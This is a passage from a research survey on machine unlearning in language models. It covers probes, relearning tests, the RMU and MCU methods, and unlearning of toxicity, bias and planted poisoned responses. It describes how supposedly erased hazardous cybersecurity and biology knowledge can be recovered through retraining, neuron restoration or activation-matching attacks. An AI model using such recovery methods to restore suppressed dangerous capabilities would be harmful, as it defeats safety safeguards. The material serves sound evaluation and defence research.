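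Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. When the models were scored in the usual way, by the option they chose, accuracy had fallen towards chance while general ability held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. The two measures can disagree because choosing an option also requires the model to match the answer to its letter. An unlearned model asked to pick the company that bribed Talvik from options A to D might choose a letter at random and still give the name "Norbru" a higher probability than the other three names.

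The methods with the best scores on the standard test worked somewhat like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but still fired weakly on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted how the model calculated its answer without erasing the underlying knowledge. One would expect this from RMU's loss function.

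After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method intended to withstand later fine-tuning), by contrast, the models appeared to compute the correct answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. For the Talvik question, "Norbru" would become the leading candidate halfway through the network and then lose its lead in the last few layers. The damage was also less selective, affecting cybersecurity text and other text alike.

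In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a small group of altered neurons to their original state and got the lost answers back. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The small group had more plausibly been blocking knowledge stored elsewhere than holding facts that unlearning removed, because so few neurons are unlikely to store the answers to so many different questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a companion post, Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get even a single fact wrong.

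The count of 14 is an imperfect measure of what remains. Answering most questions correctly is well above chance, but some correct answers may simply sound more plausible than the alternatives, and the right baseline is unknown without a reference model retrained without the facts. The other nine models didn't necessarily forget, since strong enough noise could also spoil the ranking. The researchers didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, as the news site Infobae notes in its account of the study.

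The companion post also shows how overlap between facts makes clean removal difficult. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing its contribution to the first fact could damage the second. Shone and Dunlap argue that a method that truly erased dangerous knowledge might therefore score badly on current benchmarks, because it would also damage knowledge that they require a model to keep. They suggest separating dangerous knowledge during the original training. Anthropic described a version of this in July 2026 in which specific modules hold the dual-use knowledge and an operator can switch them on or off.

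### Measuring what two models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to measure what remains inside a model after unlearning. They first used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to classify whether a text belonged to the forget set. On both TOFU and MUSE, the probes could still do this after every major unlearning method the researchers tried, even when the standard forgetting score suggested success. Goel and colleagues call this "shallow unlearning".

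A successful probe doesn't show how much unlearning has changed, so they also compared the unlearned model with the original. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set, B the original model's activations for that text, and U the unlearned model's activations. The mutual information I(Y; B) measures how much B reveals about Y. Goel and colleagues split it into two parts, and do the same for U:

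I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

I(Y; U) = new information + residual knowledge

Residual knowledge is the information that both the original and unlearned models contain about Y, which is whether a text belongs to the forget set. Unlearned knowledge is the information about Y that only the original contains, and new information is what only the unlearned model contains. If a tester uses equal numbers of texts from inside and outside the forget set, Y contains one bit of information. If the original's activations reveal 0.9 bits and the two models share 0.7 bits of that, unlearning has removed 0.2 bits.

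To estimate the shared part, the researchers trained one probe on each model's final layer and required the two probes to make the same predictions. The better the probes predict Y under this constraint, the more information the models share. The result is a lower bound on the shared information. Models with more residual knowledge also tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data, which suggests that the measure is practically important. Goel and colleagues propose using it as a risk score to decide when a model should withhold an answer.

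Still, Y records only whether a text was in the forget set, so a probe can recognise the articles about Talvik without recovering the name of the company that bribed him. A probe might also recognise texts about him in a reference model retrained without the forget set, because the texts share his name and mention the same bridge, so zero isn't necessarily the right target for residual knowledge.

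The estimate can also overstate how much knowledge remains after RMU. If unlearning makes every text in the forget set produce abnormally large activations, a probe on the unlearned model can easily pick these texts out. A probe on the original model may pick them out too, for unrelated reasons. The estimate then counts the probes' agreement as residual knowledge, even though the unlearned model's probe is detecting the abnormal activations. A high estimate is therefore better evidence of leftover facts for methods that don't mark the forget set in this way.

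Such marks are a privacy risk. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports that auditors could still detect traces of data that a language model was supposed to have forgotten. It also reports that an attacker who compares the model before and after unlearning can more easily work out what someone wanted removed. In Talvik's case, the comparison could reveal that somebody had asked for the bribery articles to be removed, which is itself damaging.

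### How connected facts leak

Some facts come back more easily than others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, investigated whether this depends on how densely a fact connects to the rest of what a model knows. They drew two networks of names. One linked 1,296 characters, places and objects that appear together in chapters of the Harry Potter books, and the other linked 1,550 names that appear together in Wikipedia articles about US senators from 2000 to 2010. They then gave each test question a score for "entanglement":

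score = Σ freq(n) · 0.85^hops(n)

The sum runs over the names n in the question, where freq(n) is how often the name appears and hops(n) is the number of links between it and the nearest of a few central names. A question that mentions Harry and a minor character two links away, once each, scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72. Mentioning another character one link away raises the score to 2.57.

Shah and colleagues tested four models with between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models recalled facts more often when the question had a high score, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning with Eldan and Russinovich's method of substitute answers, the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, it became negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25. Simply making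 every answer less likely would have moved the correlation towards zero without reversing it. The researchers attribute the reversal to well-connected facts sharing weights with many other facts in the forget set, so that gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly.

They then reworded questions to raise or lower the score without changing their meaning. The table shows how often the unlearned models recalled the fact before and after the rewording.

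| Change to the question | After substitute answers | After gradient ascent with a retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| More connected names | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Fewer connected names | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

The rise from 11% to 69% may be due to the extra names, which give a model extra clues and might also help a retrained reference. The rise from 37% to 62% is stronger evidence that the facts remained, because the model answered correctly more often with the same weights and fewer clues. Gradient ascent apparently tied part of the damage to certain names and left many of the facts in the weights.

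The table doesn't fit the negative correlation after gradient ascent, which implies that questions with high scores should start with lower recall. Their recall starts at 37%, against 13% for questions with low scores. The selected questions may not be typical of the whole set. The correlations are also modest, and one of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. Shah and colleagues nevertheless used the scores to predict, before any unlearning, which questions would produce facts and which inventions. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor with limited time could use such predictions to decide which questions to test first.

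On these results, the two methods would leave the model that learned about Talvik vulnerable to different questions. If it was trained on substitute answers, a question that also mentions Marsk, the bridge and the city council would be more likely to get it to mention the bribe. If it was trained with gradient ascent, a plainer question might work better.

### Forgetting a person

A request for erasure often covers everything that identifies a person, which may include photographs and documents as well as written facts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, studied this in vision-language models, which process both images and text. They created 60 synthetic people, each with 24 images, personal records and relationships to others. They trained six models on direct questions about these people, used seven families of methods to remove one or five of the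 people, and tested what remained with 4,860 new questions.

Some of the questions give a name or a face and ask for an attribute. Others give an attribute, a record or an image and ask who the person is. A third kind combines several clues, for example to find someone related to the person. The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly after the researchers used the language-only version of MMUnlearner to unlearn five people. This version changes only the weights that matter most for processing text.

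| Question | Never trained on the profiles | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Other 55 people, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute of a known person | 10.5 | 98.6 | 44.8 | 93.7 |
| Identity from an attribute, record or image | 20.9 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 69.5 |
| Reconstruction from several clues | 24.4 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 66.3 |

The first column gives a rough idea of what guessing achieves, though it isn't a retrained reference, which would have learned about the other 55 people. Judged by direct questions alone, the method removed more than half of what the model had learned about the five people and did little harm to the rest. But the model could still identify them about half the time, and it could reconstruct facts about them from several clues as well as before. The apparent improvement on the last task is only about two answers.

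Sun and colleagues report that reducing one kind of leak can increase another. Their most striking examples come from questions about whether two pieces of evidence, such as two photographs, belong to the same person. With the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same method raised the score on these questions from 42.5% to 92.5% for the forgotten people. But the correct answer was always "yes", and the score for the other 55 people also rose, from 34.1% to 73.6%, so the method may simply have made the model say "yes" more often.

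Better forgetting was possible, but it also reduced accuracy about people the model was supposed to remember. In the 8-billion-parameter model, language-only MMUnlearner cut correct answers about the attributes of the forgotten people from 98.6% to 14.3%, not far above the 8.1% of a model that was never trained on the profiles. Reconstruction fell to 33.3%, compared with 28.9% for that model. Correct answers about the attributes of the other 55 people fell from 100% to 64%. NPO preserved almost everything about the others, but the model still correctly answered 97.1% of the attribute questions about the people it was supposed to forget.

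None of these questions asked for a model's judgement of a person, but such a judgement can draw on any of the connections they tested. If a model no longer names Norbru when asked who bribed Talvik, but still links Norbru's photograph or job title to the bridge contract, that link may be enough for it to advise an employer against him.

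## What relearning shows about removal

Suppose an engineer uses unlearning to make a model forget a hundred bribery cases. She then briefly retrains it on eighty of them and tests it on the other twenty. The eighty cases should not help, because knowing which company bribed one official doesn't help identify the company that bribed another. If the model now names the right companies in the other twenty, the information was still in its weights.

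Older relearning tests trained a model on the same facts they tested and measured how quickly it learned them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that such tests lack a reliable baseline. Any model can learn a fact it is trained on, so it is hard to say how fast relearning must be to suggest that the fact was never removed.

### Deeb and Roger's test

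Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should look the same whichever year is correct, apart from the randomness of training. With θ for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the answer, the two must share no information:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

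Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. They collected multiple-choice questions about facts that reveal little about each other, and divided them into five groups of 157. Four groups formed the training set, T, and the fifth was the held-out set, V.
2. GPT-4o turned the questions into plain sentences, which they used to unlearn all five groups from Llama 3 8B. They tried gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. They limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by at most 5%.
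3. They trained the unlearned model on the questions in T with the correct answers, using six learning rates.
4. They measured accuracy on V, kept the best learning rate, and averaged the results over two choices of V.

They then compared the result with the original model's after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy on V, unlearned and retrained / accuracy on V, original and retrained

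Three of the datasets covered knowledge from the model's original training: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and WMDP questions without near-duplicates. Every recovery rate was above 88%, but this measure includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the recovery rate is 89%, while a model that always guessed would have a rate of 36%. Counting only the points above chance, recovery would still be 82%.

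Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, retraining still brought back many of the dates. Less retraining can also restore forgotten facts. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten facts, and accuracy on the others rose from zero to more than 60% in the worst case.

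Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect facts they knew were hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. They acknowledge that a failure to recover anything is weaker evidence, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts might then not reveal the rest.

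### The duplicate names

The fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, paired computer-generated names with random birth years. The model couldn't have known these facts, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to it by fine-tuning (further training after the original training). In an early version of the paper, retraining recovered these facts, as it did those in the other datasets. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger discovered that a few names appeared more than once, with different birth years.

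With the duplicates replaced, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but it remained high for RMU. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates mattered so much. A rate below 35% is close to the minimum if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, since guessing gives about 25%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed almost all the information about the birthdays.

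Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly argues that, in models that process images and text, invented facts are often isolated from the model's other knowledge, and running the fine-tuning in reverse may be enough to undo them. But the birthdays differed from the historical dates in two ways. The model learned them last, and they had no connection to anything else it knew. Adding invented birthdays early in a model's original training would show which difference matters.

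This is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning. Removing those facts is probably easier than removing knowledge from the original training, so a method that succeeds on these benchmarks may still fail on that knowledge, though failing them still counts against a method. Invented facts also make it practical to retrain a reference model without them, so the benchmarks with the best control tend to test the less realistic case. Talvik's articles were part of the model's original training, so the results for historical dates are the better guide to his case.

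However, models sometimes recover invented facts too. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on the fictional TOFU authors they had unlearned. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training regained the answers quickly, and faster than a model retrained without those authors learned them. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) used only a tenth of the forget set for relearning and found that one version of NPO stayed close to the retrained reference throughout. Facts about real history can return even when the retraining data includes none of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), fine-tuning an unlearned model on questions from outside the forget set raised the share of facts revealed to 58%.

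### Whether retraining teaches the answers

The most serious objection to these tests is that the retraining may supply the knowledge it appears to uncover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the other questions improved significantly, although it had never been trained on the biographies. The same improvement in an unlearned model would look like recovered knowledge.

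When further training restores a model's accuracy, the training examples can't always have taught it the answers. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. The model answered about 400 more questions correctly, far more than five examples could have taught it.

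The extent of recovery may depend on the form of the test, though. When Feng and colleagues scored retrained models by the answer letter the models chose, accuracy returned to about its original level. It did not when they compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, especially after NPO. Relearning also took fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning material.

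Another objection is that retraining may only repair general damage. Suppose a model that never read any hazardous papers would score 35% on WMDP from ordinary biology. If unlearning damages a model so much that its score falls to 25%, and retraining repairs the damage and raises the score to 35%, the model has gained ten points without recovering any forgotten facts. Damage can also make unlearning look more durable than it is. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little.

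The same control addresses both objections. A tester gives the retrained reference, which never saw the forget set, the same retraining and compares the final scores. Both models can learn from the examples used in retraining. In the biology example, the reference would also finish at 35%, so the ten-point gain would no longer count as recovered knowledge. If the unlearned model finished at 60% instead, its lead over the reference would count as recovered knowledge.

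Even with a retrained reference as a control, one relearning run is not enough to judge unlearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) ran many versions of the same attack on models and their retrained references. No model recovered anything when the attack used the training algorithm SGD, and every model lost its general abilities when it used Adafactor, so neither version could distinguish good unlearning from bad. Training on a mixture of forgotten and retained examples recovered the most, while training on paraphrases of the forgotten examples recovered far less.

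Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this control to show that a model's outputs can be a poor guide to what it retains. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they went on to train both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with multiplication and division. Skills like these may be stored differently from single facts, but the result suggests that a model could rate Talvik exactly as the reference does and still retain a trace of its earlier negative association.

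A new model with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. Lee and colleagues found that training a new model in this way on the outputs of an ordinary unlearned model also made relearning considerably slower. This takes far more computation than normal unlearning because the new model has to be trained from scratch. A version that needs less computation starts from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. It matched the reference's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the computation of full retraining.

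### Opposite results in image generators

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, ran the same comparison on small image generators. One had learned to draw handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had to forget the digit 1. The other had learned faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and had to forget those labelled male. Mandal and Gottwald trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 of the forgotten images, did the same with a retrained reference, and counted how often the forgotten class appeared among 128 new images:

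relative recovery = change in the unlearned model's share / change in the reference's share

A value above one means that the forgotten class returned more strongly than in a model that had never seen it.

| Unlearning method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Feature unlearning | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |
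| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same four methods fell below the reference on digits and above it on faces, so the data mattered more than the choice of method. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the digit was forgotten and that the faces were still encoded in the model. The conclusion about faces is sounder, because a model that relearns the digit 1 much more slowly than one that never saw it doesn't match the reference either. Unlearning may have trained the model to avoid that shape, in which case the forget set would still be affecting it. The zero for gradient ascent is even weaker evidence of forgetting, because that method had ruined the images. Each figure also comes from a single run.

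### Why relearning is easy

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on texts to be forgotten and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations varied most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation and reflect features that many texts share, such as topic or sentence structure. The many minor components reflect what is specific to each text.

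Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Their simplified theory predicts how much of the change along component k disappears after T steps of relearning:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. If c · σ_k² is 0.5 for a dominant component, ten steps reverse 99% of the change along it, but only 5% of the change along a component with a hundredth of the variance. A thousand steps would also reverse the second change under this formula, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it would remain in practice because updates from different texts tend to cancel out along minor components.

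Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore takes the dominant components out of each activation before computing the forget loss. Combined with RMU, the loss becomes

L = E_F[Σ_t ‖P(h(t)) − c·u‖²]

where h(t) is the activation at token t, c·u is RMU's random target, and P removes the average activation's direction and the largest components. They also combined MCU with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of the MLP layers perpendicular to what they were, and with CIR, Sondej and Yang's filter for shared directions. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions after Deeb and Roger's retraining, in per cent. Guessing gives about 25%. SAM is an older technique that looks for weights where small changes make little difference.

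| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 43.3 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

On the two hazardous subjects, adding MCU to RMU alone made almost no difference. It helped more when added to CIR, and CIR, MCU and MLP Breaking together brought biology scores close to chance while lowering general knowledge scores by less than one point. In cybersecurity, SAM did better than MCU. The held-out sets had only about 40 questions in cybersecurity and 29 in biology, so a gap of three points could easily be noise.

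Xiao and colleagues also tested MCU, their own method, against an attack designed to defeat it. The attack trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Accuracy in cybersecurity reached 28.7% with MCU and 35.8% without it, both slightly lower than after ordinary retraining. In biology it reached 28.0% and 31.8%, both slightly higher. Anyone able to run this attack would already have the original model. In Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, MCU also narrowed the gap between accuracy before and after retraining. MCU's developers ran all these tests. Comparing MCU with a model that never learned the facts would require using invented facts.

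### Facts and judgements

None of these studies tested whether relearning a fact restores a judgement, or the reverse. They measured facts, skills and images.

The closest evidence concerns which kinds of training bring a fact back. *BLUR* (2025) reported that unlearned models recover more when the new training text is closer in topic to the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this comparison had given some texts more training steps than others. With equal training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared, and even "Lorem ipsum" filler text revived Harry Potter answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

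Yoon and colleagues then made a model forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could give their full names. They retrained it either on other facts about the same authors or on the full names of different authors. Retraining on different authors' names restored the forgotten names consistently better. In one comparison after gradient ascent, it did so within a few steps, while retraining on other facts about the forgotten authors restored none, even though some of those questions mentioned the forgotten names. The form of the question seems to have mattered more than the person it was about.

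If this holds for judgements, and the model does not infer its distrust of Talvik from the bribe each time, training it on who bribed other officials might restore its recall of who bribed him. Its hiring advice might not change, because a request for advice has a different form. Training it to rate other officials might restore its low rating of Talvik but not its recall of the bribe.

Deeb and Roger's split of the facts could test this. A researcher would invent 200 officials and randomly choose 100 to have taken bribes and 100 to have refused them. One model's original training would include opinion-free news reports about all 200, and a reference model would train without the reports. After making the first model unlearn the reports, the researcher would retrain copies of both models on 160 of the officials and test them on the other 40, half of whom had taken bribes. One pair of copies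 would relearn who paid or offered the bribes, and another pair would learn only trust ratings taken from the original model.

The corrupt officials were chosen at random, so nothing in the retraining could reveal which of the 40 deserved distrust. Suppose the reference rates both groups at about 55 out of 100, while the unlearned model rates the honest officials at 57 and the corrupt ones at 38. The 19-point gap must then come from something left in the unlearned model's weights. The gap would stay the same if retraining lowered its ratings of officials in general.

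| Retraining on | What returns for the other 40 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes | Facts and distrust | The model infers distrust from the facts, or one suppression had covered both |
| Bribes | Facts only | The distrust was separate, and is gone or still hidden |
| Ratings | Distrust only | The distrust is stored separately from the facts |
| Ratings | Facts and distrust | The two share part of their representation, or one suppression had covered both |

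Two more pairs of copies would be useful, one retrained on filler text and the other on ratings of something unrelated, such as hotels. If the hotel ratings alone brought back the distrust, practice in giving ratings would have been enough to uncover it. Whenever only the distrust returns, a thorough search for the facts is still necessary.

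## Unlearning toxicity, bias and planted attitudes

The experiment with 200 officials would show whether a model stores distrust of a person separately from the facts about him. It has not been run, so the closest evidence comes from attempts to unlearn toxic language, social stereotypes and responses that an attacker planted in the training data. These all differ from distrust of one person, but the results suggest where a model stores unwanted attitudes and how well current methods remove them.

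### Where models store facts and toxicity

Atil and colleagues base their contrast between facts and toxicity partly on earlier studies of factual recall. When a model processes a statement, the relevant information sits mainly at the subject, the object and the last token. Information about the subject is strongest in the early layers and information about the object in the early to middle layers, while the last token matters most from the middle layers onwards. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot, leaves these locations largely unchanged. It also hardly moves the direction that represents truthfulness, but it substantially shifts the one for refusal.

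In a 2024 study, Lee, Bai and others trained a linear probe to recognise toxic text from a model's final layer. They then found weight vectors in the MLP layers, mostly the later ones, that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Subtracting these vectors made the model's output less toxic. Training the model with DPO to prefer harmless text also made it less toxic, but it left the toxic vectors largely intact and made many small changes elsewhere that steered the activations around them. Preference training had therefore suppressed the toxicity, much as refusal training suppresses a fact.

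Atil and colleagues trained toxicity probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For most pairs of layers, the cosine between the probes' directions was below 0.5, so the toxicity direction at one layer is a poor guide to the direction at another. At layer 11, the probe's weight was spread over many dimensions. They conclude that changing one direction or a few neurons is unlikely to be enough.

This is weaker evidence for a contrast with facts than it seems. The analysis has no matching probes for facts, and the direction for a fact might also change from layer to layer. Toxicity is also a broad category, whereas a model's distrust of Oren Talvik concerns one man. That distrust could depend on the tokens of his name in the early layers, as a fact about him does, and have little in common with toxicity.

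### An objective designed for toxicity

Atil and colleagues first tried to unlearn toxicity with the loss they had developed for dangerous knowledge, a version of RMU that compares the directions of activations but not their lengths and adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining during training. This loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

Their second loss uses the probes. At each chosen layer i, a logistic regression learns to separate toxic from harmless text, and its weights give a toxicity direction w_i. The forget loss is

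L_forget = E_toxic[Σ_i (h_i(x) · w_i)²]

where h_i(x) is the activation at the last token of a toxic text x. The dot product grows as the activation aligns with the toxicity direction. If it is 3 in one layer and 1 in another, the two layers add 9 and 1 to the loss, so training concentrates on the layer where the toxic signal is stronger. The loss reaches zero when every activation is perpendicular to its layer's direction. Atil and colleagues applied it to nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model, and used Wikipedia text as the retain set.

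This loss reduced toxicity by 6–24% across four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. To account for lost ability, they also calculated a combined score:

score = (1 − toxicity) · (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Accuracy here comes from MMLU, the general-knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Before unlearning | Ordinary RMU | Layer-wise probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
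| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Only Llama's score improved much. Mistral was one of the two models whose toxicity fell most, but its score rose by just 0.02, so it probably lost general knowledge as well. By contrast, the version of RMU for dangerous knowledge beat the older methods on the other three models but scored zero on Llama. The right objective seems to depend on the model as well as on what someone wants to remove.

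In further tests on Llama, changing one or two layers had almost no effect on toxicity. Changing three or more worked better on average, especially if they included middle and late layers. In Olmo3, however, the model's output became less toxic even though the forget loss in the late layers rose sharply during training, so removing the direction from every layer was evidently unnecessary.

These tests measure the models' output, so the toxicity could still be in the weights, as it was after DPO. Another weakness is that one annotated dataset, TRuST, supplied both the training examples for the probes and the classifier that scored the results. The method may therefore be better at avoiding what this classifier recognises than at avoiding abuse in general.

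Success at unlearning toxicity would not settle the question about Talvik, because a model can express distrust politely. The toxicity results are still relevant, because the choice of objective made a large difference even though the target was the same both times. If the loss was designed for facts, putting examples of a distrustful attitude in the forget set may not be enough to remove that attitude.

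### Erasing a sentiment direction

Dang and colleagues, who unlearned hazardous knowledge with a sentiment vector and thereby changed how models labelled unrelated texts, also tried removing sentiment from the activations. If h is the original activation on a text from the forget set and v is the sentiment direction, with length one, the new target is

h − c · (h · v) · v

When c = 1, the target has no component along v. The paper reports that removing the direction from positive to negative made models more positive, and that removing the direction from negative to positive made them more negative. But reversing v leaves the formula unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, so both removals should produce the same model. Consistent with this, both versions of Zephyr-7B scored 49.5% on general knowledge and 35.4% on the hazardous subjects, and the two versions of Mistral-7B were within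 0.2 points of each other.

Putting the two sets of results together gives a different picture of what happened:

| Share of texts labelled positive | Zephyr, before | Zephyr, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive texts | 91.6% | 66.6% | 89.8% | 39.8% |
| Negative texts | 13.3% | 53.2% | 3.7% | 26.9% |
| Difference | 78.3 | 13.4 | 86.1 | 12.9 |

The models had mostly lost the ability to tell positive texts from negative ones. If an engineer removed a like–dislike direction to make a model neutral about Talvik, the model might rate him the same as Jonas Erdal, the official with no scandal, only because it now rated everyone alike. To detect this, a tester would have to include officials whom the model should still rate poorly.

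Adding a vector is different because its sign matters. After unlearning with the vector pointing towards negative, Mistral labelled 62.8% of positive texts as negative, up from 10.2%. Dang and colleagues also added concept vectors while a model was running, without changing its weights. This changed the model's truthfulness but did not selectively remove the hazardous knowledge. The choice of direction can therefore change a model's attitude without making it forget anything.

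### Unlearning social bias

Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) targeted stereotypes directly in *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*. They used BBQ, a set of questions about short texts that mention people from different social groups. A question in this style might describe an older and a younger job applicant and ask which one struggled with the computer. The ambiguous version gives too little information to answer, so naming the older applicant reveals a stereotype. The disambiguated version includes the answer in the text.

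Their method, Selective Disentanglement Unlearning (SDU), has three stages:

1. They train a copy of the model on biased answers and mark the weights with unusually large gradients. The threshold in each layer is μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients' sizes and k is a chosen constant. They then flip a random share of the marks to avoid fitting the training examples too narrowly.
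2. They train the original model on fair answers to the same questions, compare its activations on biased and fair data, and calculate a correction for each layer from the difference.
3. They apply the correction only to the marked weights.

The table compares SDU with two simpler methods. Fairness is accuracy on BBQ, and reasoning is average accuracy on six general tests.

| Method | Mistral-7B, fairness | Mistral-7B, reasoning | Mixtral-8x7B, fairness | Mixtral-8x7B, reasoning |
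|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.3% | 52.6% | 45.3% | 62.2% |
| Training on fair answers | 83.4% | 50.5% | 90.1% | 59.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.2% | 35.1% | 91.3% | 45.1% |
| SDU | 90.9% | 50.9% | 94.5% | 59.8% |

SDU gave the best results, but ordinary training on fair answers produced most of the gain (39 of 47 points for Mistral and 45 of 49 for Mixtral). That training teaches the model what to answer, which is closer to correction than to removal. Some of the gain may also have little to do with bias. The original Mistral answered only 42.7% of the disambiguated questions correctly, even though the texts contained the answers. Poor reading or an unfamiliar format could explain some of those errors, and training on similar questions would fix both.

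Liu, Maharjan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the models only on BBQ, the dataset they had trained them on, and that real-world data is rarely labelled as biased or fair. They did not try to find the texts from which Mistral had learned its stereotypes, and instead used biased answers as examples of the behaviour to be unlearned. SDU therefore fits the broad sense of unlearning that Triantafillou and colleagues proposed, but lacks the retrained reference that their definition requires.

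Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, developed another method for unlearning stereotyped associations because prompts that tell a model to be fair work only for predefined trigger words. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, found that biased models struggle to forget examples that fit their bias. If a model already associates procurement officials with corruption, the effect of the articles about Talvik, which fit that pattern, might be harder to remove than the effect of articles about a less likely culprit.

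### Planted responses

Data poisoning allows more controlled tests of unlearning than stereotypes do, because researchers know exactly which examples caused the unwanted behaviour. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned a small part of a training set, trained a model on the whole set, and gave all the poisoned examples to eight unlearning methods. They then compared the resulting models with one retrained without those examples.

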